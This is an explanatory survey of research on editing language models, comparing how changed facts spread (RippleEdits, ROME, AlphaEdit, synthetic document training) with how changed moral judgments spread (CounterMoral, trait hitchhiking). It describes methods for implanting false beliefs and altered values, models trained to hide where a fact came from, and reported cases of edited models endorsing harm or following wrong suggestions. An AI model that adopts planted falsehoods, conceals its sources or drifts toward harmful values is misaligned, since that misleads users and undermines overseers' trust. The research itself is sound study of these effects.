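# How changes to a language model's norms spread, compared with changes to its facts

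## What it means to edit a fact or a norm

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training; its activations, which are the numbers it computes from a particular input; and its prompt, which is the text it receives. An edit is a deliberate, targeted change to what the model says or does. Developers can make one after the main training by altering the weights, the activations or the prompt.

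Many edits concern facts, such as correcting a model that still names a footballer's old club after a transfer. Other edits concern norms, meaning the values, rules, moral judgments and character traits that guide a model's behavior. Companies write long documents about the norms they want, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and then train their models toward them. Either kind of edit can change more than its target. Researchers have a fairly clear idea of how a change to a fact should spread, because facts imply other facts. It is less clear whether changes to norms spread in a similar way, and the answer affects how far anyone can adjust one trait of a model without changing the rest.

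### Facts as triples

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. "Rome is in Italy" becomes (Rome, country, Italy). An edit changes only the object, so moving Rome to France gives (Rome, country, France). This format is convenient because a developer knows which entry to change and can check the result by asking the model which country Rome is in.

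The Rome example comes from Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, who use it to show how many facts can depend on a single one. They treat a model's knowledge as a graph, with entities as points and relations as lines between them. The ripple effect of an edit is the set of other triples that the model must add, change or delete to be consistent with the new one. If Rome is in France, so is the Colosseum, and people in Rome presumably speak another language. Giving the singer Prince a new sibling affects far fewer facts. Because the consequences of an edit can continue almost indefinitely, Cohen and colleagues test only those within two steps of the edited subject or object. The editing methods they tried often missed even these.

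### Why norms fit the triple badly

Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, apply the same format to moral judgments. Each triple has an action, a verb and a judgment. One edit changes what "cheating on an exam" shows from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They deliberately chose odd edits because models already judge ordinary cases conventionally, and pulling a model away from its usual answer is a harder test.

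Although this edit looks the same in form as moving Rome from Italy to France, a model that accepts the new judgment has no logical reason to drop the old one. An ingenious way of cheating on an exam can show both creativity and dishonesty, whereas a city is in only one country, so placing Rome in France rules out Italy.

The slots also change their meaning from one edit to the next. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan et al., 2025) uses the same triple in two ways. In one, the subject is a situation and the object is what the model does in it. In the other, the subject is a behavior and the object is the verdict on it. Editing the verdict does not determine what the model does, so a model could call cheating creative and still refuse to help a student cheat.

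Values are even harder to represent as a single entry. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, follow the psychologist Milton Rokeach in treating values as standards that guide action and show most clearly when challenged. They formally define a value as a function that takes a scenario with two possible actions and returns one of them. On this account, honesty is a rule for filling in indefinitely many triples, including ones for situations that no one has described yet. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, define a value more loosely as any behavioral trait that a model can express in its text, such as curiosity or empathy. Such a trait comes in degrees and is most naturally measured as an average score over many answers, so there is no single entry for an editor to overwrite.

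Opinions about factual matters fall somewhere between facts and norms. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested edits meant to replace a model's opinion with a different one. The edits changed the opinion without changing the reasons that would normally support it. Before the edit, models usually gave evidence for what they said. Afterwards, they tended to leave out evidence for the new opinion or give evidence against it, and they often went back to the old opinion when challenged.

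Editing a model's facts can also change its norms. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares a model before and after a batch of factual edits and reports that the edited model more often endorsed dominance and more readily justified harm or deception. The edited model also reframed entertainers as political figures with ties to Albania or the USSR, which matched the content of the edits. The moral shift may therefore come more from general damage to the model than from particular facts affecting particular norms.

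### Ways of making the change

The most direct method rewrites a few weights by calculation. Meng and colleagues built one called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME (the name has nothing to do with the city). It treats a matrix $W$ in one middle layer as a lookup table, in which a vector standing for the subject, the key, retrieves a vector that carries what the model has learned about that subject, the value. The method first runs the model on short texts that end in the subject's name and averages the activations to get the key $k_*$. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that leads the model to name the new object, with a penalty for changing the model's general idea of what the subject is. Finally it updates the matrix:

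$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$$

Here $C$ summarizes the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between $v_*$ and what the old matrix returned for $k_*$. The new matrix returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In its simplest form, the dataset consists of demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers that show the desired trait, and the model learns to produce similar answers. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used only 50 demonstrations per trait. Liu and colleagues generated 5,000 prompts per value.

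In preference training, each example has two answers to the same prompt, and the update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Arora and colleagues assembled such data for 15 values by searching existing collections for pairs in which exactly one answer expressed a given value, such as honesty. If the other answer was originally labeled as preferred, they swapped the labels.

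In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt instead of training on supplied ones, and a grader scores them. In the variant that most of these studies use, the update makes answers that score above the average for that prompt more likely. The grader might check arithmetic or rate how strongly an answer expresses a trait.

A less obvious method is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a developer generates many texts that take some claim or principle as given and trains the model on them as if they were ordinary text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early experiment on the idea. Researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, though it had seen no demonstration of Pangolin doing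 so.

Two methods edit a model's behavior without changing its weights. A steering vector is a direction that a developer adds to the model's activations while it runs, to strengthen or weaken a trait. To find the direction, developers usually collect answers that express the trait and answers that express its opposite, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. A system prompt is a simpler method. It is an instruction placed before the conversation, such as "be candid", and deleting it undoes the edit.

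Hunter and colleagues used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to target the same traits and found that the two methods changed other traits in different patterns.

### Two things called a neighborhood

Writers on model editing use "neighborhood" for the ideas close to an edited one, and the word covers two groups that need opposite treatment.

Some neighbors ought to change because they follow from the edit. If an edit moves Rome to France but the model still places the Colosseum in Italy, the edit has spread too little. This happens easily with direct weight edits. Meng and colleagues note that their editing method, ROME, works in only one direction, so a developer has to make two edits to change both "the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle."

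Other neighbors resemble the edited idea but should not change. Meng and colleagues use "neighbor" in this sense. Their neighborhood tests use other subjects for which the old object is still true. For an edit about Rome, these would be cities like Milan and Naples. One of their examples changes the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After this edit, some methods also made the model describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist. This kind of spread is a failure of locality, the degree to which an edit leaves unrelated knowledge and behavior unchanged.

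The same amount of movement can therefore count as a success or a failure, depending on which neighbor moved. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, record two pairs of labels for the distinction: "entailed" against "neutral" facts, and "in-scope" against "out-of-scope" ones. Sorting the neighbors of the two running examples gives something like this:

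| Edit | Follows, so ought to change | Resembles it, but ought to stay | Hard to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome moves from Italy to France | The Colosseum is in France. The Eternal City is in France. | Milan is in Italy. The Tiber runs through Rome. | Which city is the capital of Italy? Did the border move, or did the city? |
| Cheating on an exam shows creativity, where it showed dishonesty | Bending the rules during an exam shows creativity. | Lying to a friend shows dishonesty. Universities punish cheating. | Does plagiarism show creativity? Is cheating still wrong? Should the model help a student cheat? |

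Even the Rome edit has an entry in the last column. Hase and colleagues argue that this is normal, because model editing inherits the old, unsolved philosophical problem of how a rational person should revise beliefs. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and there is no accepted rule for choosing among these. The consequences also depend on what else the model takes to be true, so two rational believers can draw different conclusions from the same news. Some edits are so drastic that nobody can list what follows. For example, if the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo missions would have brought back cheese.

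In the cheating example, most of what a developer would care about falls in the doubtful column, including the awkward case of plagiarism. Ripa and Davies test each edit on ten similar but distinct scenarios in which the old judgment should still apply, and by that standard the edited model should still judge that plagiarism shows dishonesty. Yet a person who really came to see cheating as a creative act would probably take a kinder view of plagiarism too, and we would think that person more consistent for it. A model that showed the same consistency would score worse on a locality test. Rules of inference can settle many such disputes about facts, but there is no agreed list of moral consequences that could settle them for norms.

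Even the "follows" column is less secure for norms than it looks, because rewording the action can bring back the old judgment. For an edit closely related to the cheating one, Ripa and Davies suggest "committing academic dishonesty" as one rewording, which already implies that the action is wrong. Moral words often describe and judge at once, whereas the name "Rome" doesn't imply which country the city is in.

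### Three ways a changed norm could spread

Where logic doesn't determine how changing one norm affects others, researchers can train or steer a model toward one norm and then measure the others. They use the term "spillover" for a change in a trait or value that the edit did not target. Hunter and colleagues measure it as the score on trait B after an edit aimed at trait A, minus the score on B before the edit. At least three patterns of spillover are plausible.

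The change might spread to ideas close in meaning, which is the nearest analogue to a factual ripple. After the cheating edit, plagiarism and other clever rule-breaking would shift most, and kindness to animals would hardly shift at all. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) builds this expectation into its measures. It sorts values into the families of Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory and counts leakage within a family as more controllable than the same amount of leakage across families. But the prediction depends on how closeness is measured. Liu and colleagues compared the written descriptions of 66 values and found that similarity between descriptions barely predicted which values moved together in training, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's activations as it applied the values was a much better predictor,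 with a correlation of up to 0.45. Values may therefore be close inside the model even when their written descriptions are not.

Alternatively, the edit might work by changing the model's persona, the character it plays when it answers, whose traits tend to appear together. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many such characters and that later training selects and refines one, the assistant. Each training example then serves as evidence about the assistant's character, making the kinds of character who would give that answer more likely. On this view, the cheating edit could affect ideas that have nothing to do with exams. Someone who praises cheating may also be deceitful or cynical about rules in general, and the model could pick up those traits too. Context should matter a great deal, because a debater assigned to defend cheating reveals little about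 their own character by doing so. Marks and colleagues point to a model that expressed wishes to harm people after it was trained to write insecure code. This broad effect disappeared when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code.

The remaining possibility is that the spread is a by-product of training itself and has little to do with what the target norm means. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, work out one mechanism. Let $s$ score how much of a trait an answer shows, let $T$ be the average of $s$ over the model's answers, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. For any trait that one can read off the text, the change in the average is

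$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

which is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If answers that earn reward also happen to show the trait, the trait rises, even though the reward never mentions it. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt passed on someone's suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test.

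Hitchhiking of this sort depends on which answers earn reward, whereas drift is the shift in traits that training causes whichever trait it targets. To detect drift, Hunter and colleagues trained copies of their models on data built like their other datasets but designed to elicit no particular trait. The cheating example needs the same kind of control. If a model becomes more lenient about plagiarism after the edit, the cause could be that plagiarism is close in meaning to cheating or that the model's character has changed. If it becomes just as lenient after training on harmless sentences about gardening, the judgment about cheating did not cause the change.

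## How far an edited fact spreads

When researchers edit a fact in a language model, they can list much of what else should change and then check whether it did. They have run such tests since 2023, mostly by replacing true facts about well-known people and places with false ones. These edits often fail to change other facts that follow from the new one, and they often damage the model's knowledge of logically unrelated facts.

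### Six tests for a single edit

In the notation of Cohen and colleagues, an edit $\delta$ replaces $(e, r, o)$ with $(e, r, o^*)$, where $e$ is the subject, and the triples that must change with it form its ripple effect, $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$. The size of this set, $|\mathcal{R}(\delta)|$, is the edit's severity. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, samples the set with six kinds of question. Here they are for an edit that gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

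| Test | What the edited model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Apply the rules that govern the relation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince, since being siblings works both ways |
| Compositionality I | Combine the edit with facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Combine the edit with facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Carminowe |
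| Subject aliasing | Give the new answer under the subject's other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Keep the other right answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Keep facts about the subject that don't depend on the edit | Prince's mother is the same person as before |

Preservation and relation specificity check that the edit has not spread too far. The other four check that it has spread far enough.

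To generate questions at scale, Cohen and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, a public database of triples, and wrote rules by hand for 54 relations. This required judgment calls. In the example above, Prince's mother should stay the same, but one of their sibling rules derives a person's mother from the sibling's mother, which would give Prince Nicholas Carminowe's mother. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same ambiguity with fathers, since either sibling could take on the other's father.

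### The first scores

Cohen and colleagues tried three methods that change a model's weights. One was ROME, the rank-one method described earlier. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and MEND trains a second network to turn ordinary training updates into more local ones. For comparison, they also left the weights alone and simply put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. These are some of their 2023 results for popular subjects, in percent correct:

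| Model and method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Aliasing | Preservation | Relation specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 25.9 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 100 | 100 | 21.2 | 43.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 5.7 | 46.4 | 21.8 | 100 | 100 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 6.7 | 45.2 | 21.2 | 100 | 100 | 24.3 | 49.6 |
| LLaMA 7B, ROME | 22.0 | 37.4 | 16.2 | 100 | 100 | 20.6 | 49.4 |
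| LLaMA 7B, prompt | 57.2 | 85.1 | 67.6 | 100 | 100 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| GPT-3, prompt | 31.0 | 86.1 | 65.6 | 100 | 100 | 83.8 | 77.7 |

The averages overstate how well the weight editors perform, because every method scores 100% on aliasing and preservation. No weight editor in the table reaches 50% on any of the other four tests. When ROME edited a fact in LLaMA, the change usually failed to spread to the fact's logical consequences, which the model drew about a fifth of the time. The edit also disrupted unrelated facts about the same subject, of which the model kept only about a fifth.

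Logical generalization was worse for popular subjects, whose facts have many more consequences. On a model called GPT-J, ROME scored 5.5% for popular subjects, compared with 53.8% for randomly chosen ones.

In most of the failures, the edit changed the model's response about the neighboring fact without making it correct. Cohen and colleagues read 200 failed answers from LLaMA after ROME edits and found that only 20.5% repeated the old answer. In 45% the model avoided answering, with text like "unknown" or "a mystery", and in the remaining 34.5% it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text.

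### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer weight editors have made modest progress on the hardest tests. AlphaEdit, one of the strongest, restricts its update to directions that leave a large sample of other stored facts unchanged. *SUIT* (2025) compares it with MEMIT and with a new editor, also called SUIT, on 100 popular edits. MEMIT scored 18.8% on logical generalization, AlphaEdit 21.0% and SUIT 25.7%. All three scored zero on the second kind of composition. AlphaEdit left other facts unchanged more often than MEMIT did, scoring 59.7% on relation specificity against MEMIT's 22.0%.

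Developers can get much higher scores by working out the consequences of an edit and editing those too. Dong and colleagues mined Wikidata for rules such as "the first lady is the spouse of the president", kept the ones that a language model judged to hold generally, and used them to generate the facts that each edit implied. They then edited the original fact and the implied ones together. On Llama-3-8B, this raised MEMIT's logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%. The success rate of the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT is less reliable when making several edits to one subject at once.

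Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, plan the implied facts and the protected facts together. Their editor reaches 72.1% on logical generalization and 72.4% on relation specificity with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. But they also gave every competing editor the neighboring facts to edit, and AlphaEdit then gets 60.5%, about three times its score in *SUIT*. The two papers also test different models, but most of that gap probably comes from giving AlphaEdit the neighboring facts. A high score under these conditions shows that a developer can install a fact's consequences one by one, not that the fact spreads to them by itself.

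Putting a new fact in the prompt still beats editing the model's weights when the comparison is fair. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, tested several methods on the same 100 edits and checked that each edit had taken effect. Retrieving the new fact and placing it in the prompt scored 0.44 on the model Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.17 for AlphaEdit and 0.15 for ROME. The unedited model also scored 0.15, presumably because some questions ask about facts that should stay the same. Since ROME only matched that score, its gains on some questions must have roughly cancelled its damage on others. The prompt had a similar lead on GPT-J, scoring 0.40 against 0.14 for AlphaEdit and 0.13 for ROME, but both weight editors beat the unedited model's 0.07.

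Ripple scores from different papers are hard to compare. One reason, according to *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), is that researchers usually score only the edits that worked. In that paper's runs of 100 edits, this left between 18 and 99 to average over, depending on the condition. Dong and colleagues found that some questions also depend on a linking fact, such as which city a university is in. A model that has the linking fact wrong can reason correctly from the edit and still lose the point.

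### Spread follows storage

A weight editor like ROME has no access to rules about siblings or first ladies. It changes numbers, and any other fact that depends on the same numbers may change with them. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, turned this idea into a measurement. Take a question $q$ and its answer $a$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a \mid q)$ is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the probability of that answer rises as the weight increases. If two facts, $x$ and $y$, rely on the same weights in the same way, their gradients point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between them measures how similar:

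$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Imagine a model with only two weights. Suppose the gradient for "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of the United States" is $(3, 4)$ and the gradient for "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks English" is $(4, 3)$. Each has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so the similarity is

$$\frac{3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3}{5 \times 5} = \frac{24}{25} = 0.96$$

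Suppose the citizenship fact, written in Chinese, has the gradient $(4, -3)$. Its similarity to the English version is $(12 - 12)/25 = 0$.

If an edit moves the two weights by a small step, $0.001 \times (3, 4)$, the probability of the citizenship answer rises by about $0.001 \times 25 = 0.025$. The probability of the language answer rises by almost as much, $0.001 \times 24 = 0.024$, and the probability of the Chinese version doesn't change. A step in the opposite direction would lower the first two probabilities and again leave the third unchanged, and nothing in the calculation depends on what the sentences mean.

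Qin and colleagues computed this similarity for pairs of facts from RippleEdits in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. They then edited the facts with ROME and MEMIT and compared the similarity with how well the related answers updated. The correlation was as high as 0.85, but it was not significant on the two tests where nothing should change. Part of the high correlation may come from the gap between two clusters in the data, which are probably successful and unsuccessful edits. Qin and colleagues note that they have not shown that shared storage causes the spread.

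Their failure cases are the most useful part for thinking about norms. All three start from an edit that makes DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

- **Negation.** The edited model also completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The edit made the original sentence and its negation more likely almost in proportion, and their gradients were very similar.
- **Over-rippling.** When the question is which language DiCaprio speaks, the model may answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". For that question, "Syria" had a much higher gradient similarity to the edited fact than "Arabic" did.
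- **Other languages.** In a model trained on both Chinese and English, an edit made in one language seldom changed the answer in the other. The similarities were mostly near zero.

Qin and colleagues sum up all three as cases of low similarity, but they measured high similarity for negation, where the edit spreads when it shouldn't. A better summary is that similarity predicts whether a neighboring answer will change, not whether it should. A model can store a sentence far from its translation, though both state the same fact, and in nearly the same place as its negation, which contradicts it. The values that Liu and colleagues studied showed a similar gap between meaning and storage.

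Huang and colleagues grouped edits to GPT-J by how close the edited fact's key was to the keys of neighboring facts inside the model. Moderate closeness was associated with better updating of implied facts. Very close keys could make updating worse when the facts needed different new answers, because one small update can't easily map nearly identical keys to different outputs. For facts that should have stayed the same, greater closeness was associated with more damage. Across five editors, an average of 62.5% of the implied facts took their new values, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same were lost.

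### Which facts get damaged

The formula for ROME shows why other facts about the edited subject are at risk. After the edit, the matrix returns the following for any key $k$:

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k$$

The last term is always the vector $\Lambda$, scaled by how much $k$ overlaps with the edited key $k_*$. Because $k_*$ represents the subject, almost any question about Rome, whether about its country, mayor or age, produces a key close to $k_*$ and receives most of the change. A question about Milan produces a key that overlaps less with $k_*$, so the change is smaller.

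Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, using small models whose training facts they controlled. They invented worlds of 200 entities and 50 relations, trained the models on them until accuracy was about 99%, and then edited single facts with ROME. Facts with the same relation but a different subject survived at least 99% of the time, compared with 17% to 57% for facts with the same subject, depending on the model.

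In worlds where a few entities have most of the connections, as in real life, the damage from editing a subject correlated strongly with the number of facts about it (0.82 to 0.94). The correlation was only about 0.3 in worlds where connections were spread evenly. Among the facts about an edited subject, the damaged ones tended to have a relation that the model represented similarly to the edited one. These were tiny models with three-word sentences, so the percentages won't carry over to large models, but the pattern fits ROME's low relation specificity in RippleEdits.

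An edit can also damage facts about other subjects. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) report that even the best editing method of the time severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. They argue that the damage spreads to facts with similar internal representations, so a developer should check those as well as facts linked to the edited one in a database.

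Their detailed results support this only in part. After 50 randomly chosen ROME edits, perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, rose by 981 for facts one step from an edit in their map of similar facts, by 1,002 for facts two steps away and by 995 for facts with no connection to an edit. Because the damage was about the same at every distance, it looks more like a general breakdown than like spread through similar facts. The same number of MEMIT edits hardly changed perplexity at any distance, so the choice of editing method made far more difference than the distance from the edit.

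The old fact can also survive an edit. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) reminded edited models of the old answer before asking the question. One model, edited to name Donald Trump as the US president, went back to Joe Biden when the prompt began "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" When the reminder was a short encyclopedia summary of the old answer, edits made with AlphaEdit reverted 72.5% of the time, although they had passed the ordinary test every time. The rate for everyday prompts is probably lower, because Xie and colleagues built this test from cases that had shown the problem. They traced the reversals to attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model picks its next one. Heads in the later layers still supplied the old answer.

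### Implanting a fact more deeply

Passing a quiz about a new fact is therefore weak evidence that a model has taken it in. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard called belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They test it in three ways, illustrated here with one of their false facts, that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

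Generality means that the model uses the fact in tasks that depend on it indirectly. Slocum and colleagues asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which should be higher if the ovens run hotter. Robustness means that the model still treats the fact as true when challenged. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. The last test examines internal representations with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, and checks whether the probe classifies the implanted fact as true.

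They compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the best one. For direct weight editing, they broke the description into single-sentence claims and implanted these with AlphaEdit. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained the model on a mix of these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

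Prompting did well on generality, but the model often dropped the fact under pressure. AlphaEdit did badly throughout. It would often install one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest, and adding more edits per claim didn't help. Document training did best overall, but its success depended on how plausible the fact was to begin with:

| Grade of fact | Example | Result of document training |
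|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held up under challenge; the strictest probe could not tell any of these from true facts |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held up under challenge; the strictest probe missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held up under challenge, but the strictest probe could detect it |
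| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often appeared in answers, but gave way under critique; probes could detect it |

Slocum and colleagues told a reasoning model to look for contradictions and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, but it kept the facts implanted by the documents about as often as it did with less reasoning. In one transcript, the model mentioned that 350°F is the common advice and still answered 450°F.

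The fact seems to spread because the documents are varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 and compared varied documents with rewordings of the original description. The two did about equally well on direct questions, but varied documents did much better on indirect ones. The descriptions behind the documents could spell out a fact's implications, so the model may have read about some consequences instead of working them out. That would be much like a developer editing the implied facts one by one. But some effects were quite far from the edited fact, as when models trained on the false law of gravity changed their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

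The same training also made models bring up the implanted topic where it didn't belong. After training on a false story about the approval of a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model might mention the drug when a user asked about careers in health policy. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data reduced this. Starting each training document with a special marker also helped, because the model learned to associate the topic with the marker.

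### Why implausible facts stay brittle

Before any training, Slocum and colleagues measured how likely the model rated the false answer relative to the true one. This predicted how well training would implant the false fact, explaining about 60% of the variation on most of their tests. A false report about a golfer conflicts with a few news stories, while a false law of gravity conflicts with what the model has learned about orbits, tides and the rest of school physics, and training on 40,000 documents can't overwrite all of that. The conflicting knowledge is still in the weights, and a prompt that asks for criticism can lead the model to use it. This would explain why the model trained on the inverse cube law applied it when solving physics problems, but correctly identified it as an error when asked to critique a text that stated it.

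More evidence helps with such facts, but only up to a point. For one egregious fact, training on 40,000 different documents led the model to give the false answer 80% of the time. With 2,000 documents repeated to reach the same total amount of training, the rate was 50%. For more plausible facts, the smaller set did almost as well.

A probe that can tell an implanted fact from a true one does not show that the model treats the implanted fact as false. The synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web text, and the probe could be detecting that difference in style.

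Slocum and colleagues worked only with separate factual claims and left normative beliefs for others to study, although developers now use the same kind of documents to train values.

### Facts placed in the prompt

Document training needs a new run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed in a marked field of its prompt. They generated documents for about ten thousand false facts and trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on them, putting each document's fact in the field before it. Then they tested the model on facts it had never seen.

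An answer counted only if it relied on the fact and did not cite the prompt as its source. The original model met this standard in 9% of its answers to simple questions. The rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

Prompts do well in RippleEdits but badly in the tests of belief depth, partly because a model can follow a fact without adopting it. A ripple test only checks whether the answer fits the new fact. The original Qwen3-8B often gave answers that fit, but they nearly always included where the fact had come from.

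The trained model usually used a fact from the prompt in causal questions and rough estimates nearly as often as a model trained on documents about that one fact. However, it gave up the fact more easily when a user pushed back. It also did worst on recent events, which had been among the easiest facts to implant with documents. When it had no earlier knowledge of an event, it tended to cite the prompt as its source. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for not citing its source, which raised the scores further. They trust those scores less because the reward was almost the same as the measurement.

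In the same comparison, they found that models trained on documents about a single false fact lost, as a side effect, much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones. The model trained to take facts from its prompt kept most of that ability. They tested this by asking the models whether various things were real or fictional, including famous fictions such as Hogwarts and invented names such as "orrenite". Neither kind of model did worse on three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic.

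## Editing a moral judgment with tools made for facts

Researchers have tried several fact-editing tools on moral judgments, so we can compare moral edits with factual ones fairly directly. The main test is CounterMoral, Ripa and Davies's benchmark, which includes the edit about cheating on an exam. The edits usually took hold, but the benchmark provides much less evidence of how far they spread.

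### How CounterMoral tests an edit

CounterMoral contains over 1,200 edits, which Ripa and Davies generated mostly with GPT-4. For each of four ethical theories, they had GPT-4 list 30 broad actions, such as "stealing from a store", and ten narrower versions of each. It then supplied a verb, a usual verdict and an unusual one. For example, one edit changes "confessing to a mistake demonstrates accountability" to "confessing to a mistake demonstrates self-incrimination".

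They applied five methods to GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019:

- **Plain fine-tuning** trains one layer of the model on the new sentence.
- **LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose output adds to theirs.
- **ROME** works as it does for facts, with the action in place of the subject.
- **SERAC** stores edits outside the model. A classifier decides whether a prompt falls within the scope of an edit, and if so, a second model answers it.
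- **IKE** puts the new judgment in the prompt, along with several demonstrations of it.

Reliability measures how often the new verdict is the model's top prediction for the edited sentence. Two further scores repeat this test after rewording either the action ("shoplifting from a retail outlet") or the verb ("is considered" for "is seen as"). The neighborhood score measures how much probabilities change in sentences about other actions, where the old verdict should still apply, so lower is better. These are the results for the specific actions, pooled across the four theories:

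| Test | Plain fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited sentence | 0.63 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Action reworded | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Verb reworded | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Neighborhood score | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.0 | 0.0027 |

The scores for the edits themselves may be too high if the scoring used teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, this means giving the model the correct answer along with the question and checking its prediction for each token separately. A model can then get the second half of "self-incrimination" right without having produced the first half. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every editing method scored lower when models wrote freely instead, especially the weaker methods.

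### Why ROME missed reworded actions

After a ROME edit, the model gave the new verdict every time for the edited sentence but only about a quarter of the time when the action was reworded. Ripa and Davies attribute this to ROME's need for a subject. They used the action as the subject, so rewording the action removes the phrase the edit depends on.

ROME mostly affects prompts whose keys overlap with the edited key, which in this case comes from the last token of the action. "Pilfering items from a shop" produces a different key from "stealing from a store", so the edit may have little effect on it. GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so changing the verb that follows the action does not change the key. Any weakening of the edit from rewording that verb must arise later in the model.

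On the same model, ROME had passed all the alias tests in RippleEdits, the benchmark for factual ripple effects. The two benchmarks score answers differently, but part of the gap probably arises because Prince has only a handful of names, which a database can list, while people can describe a theft in countless ways.

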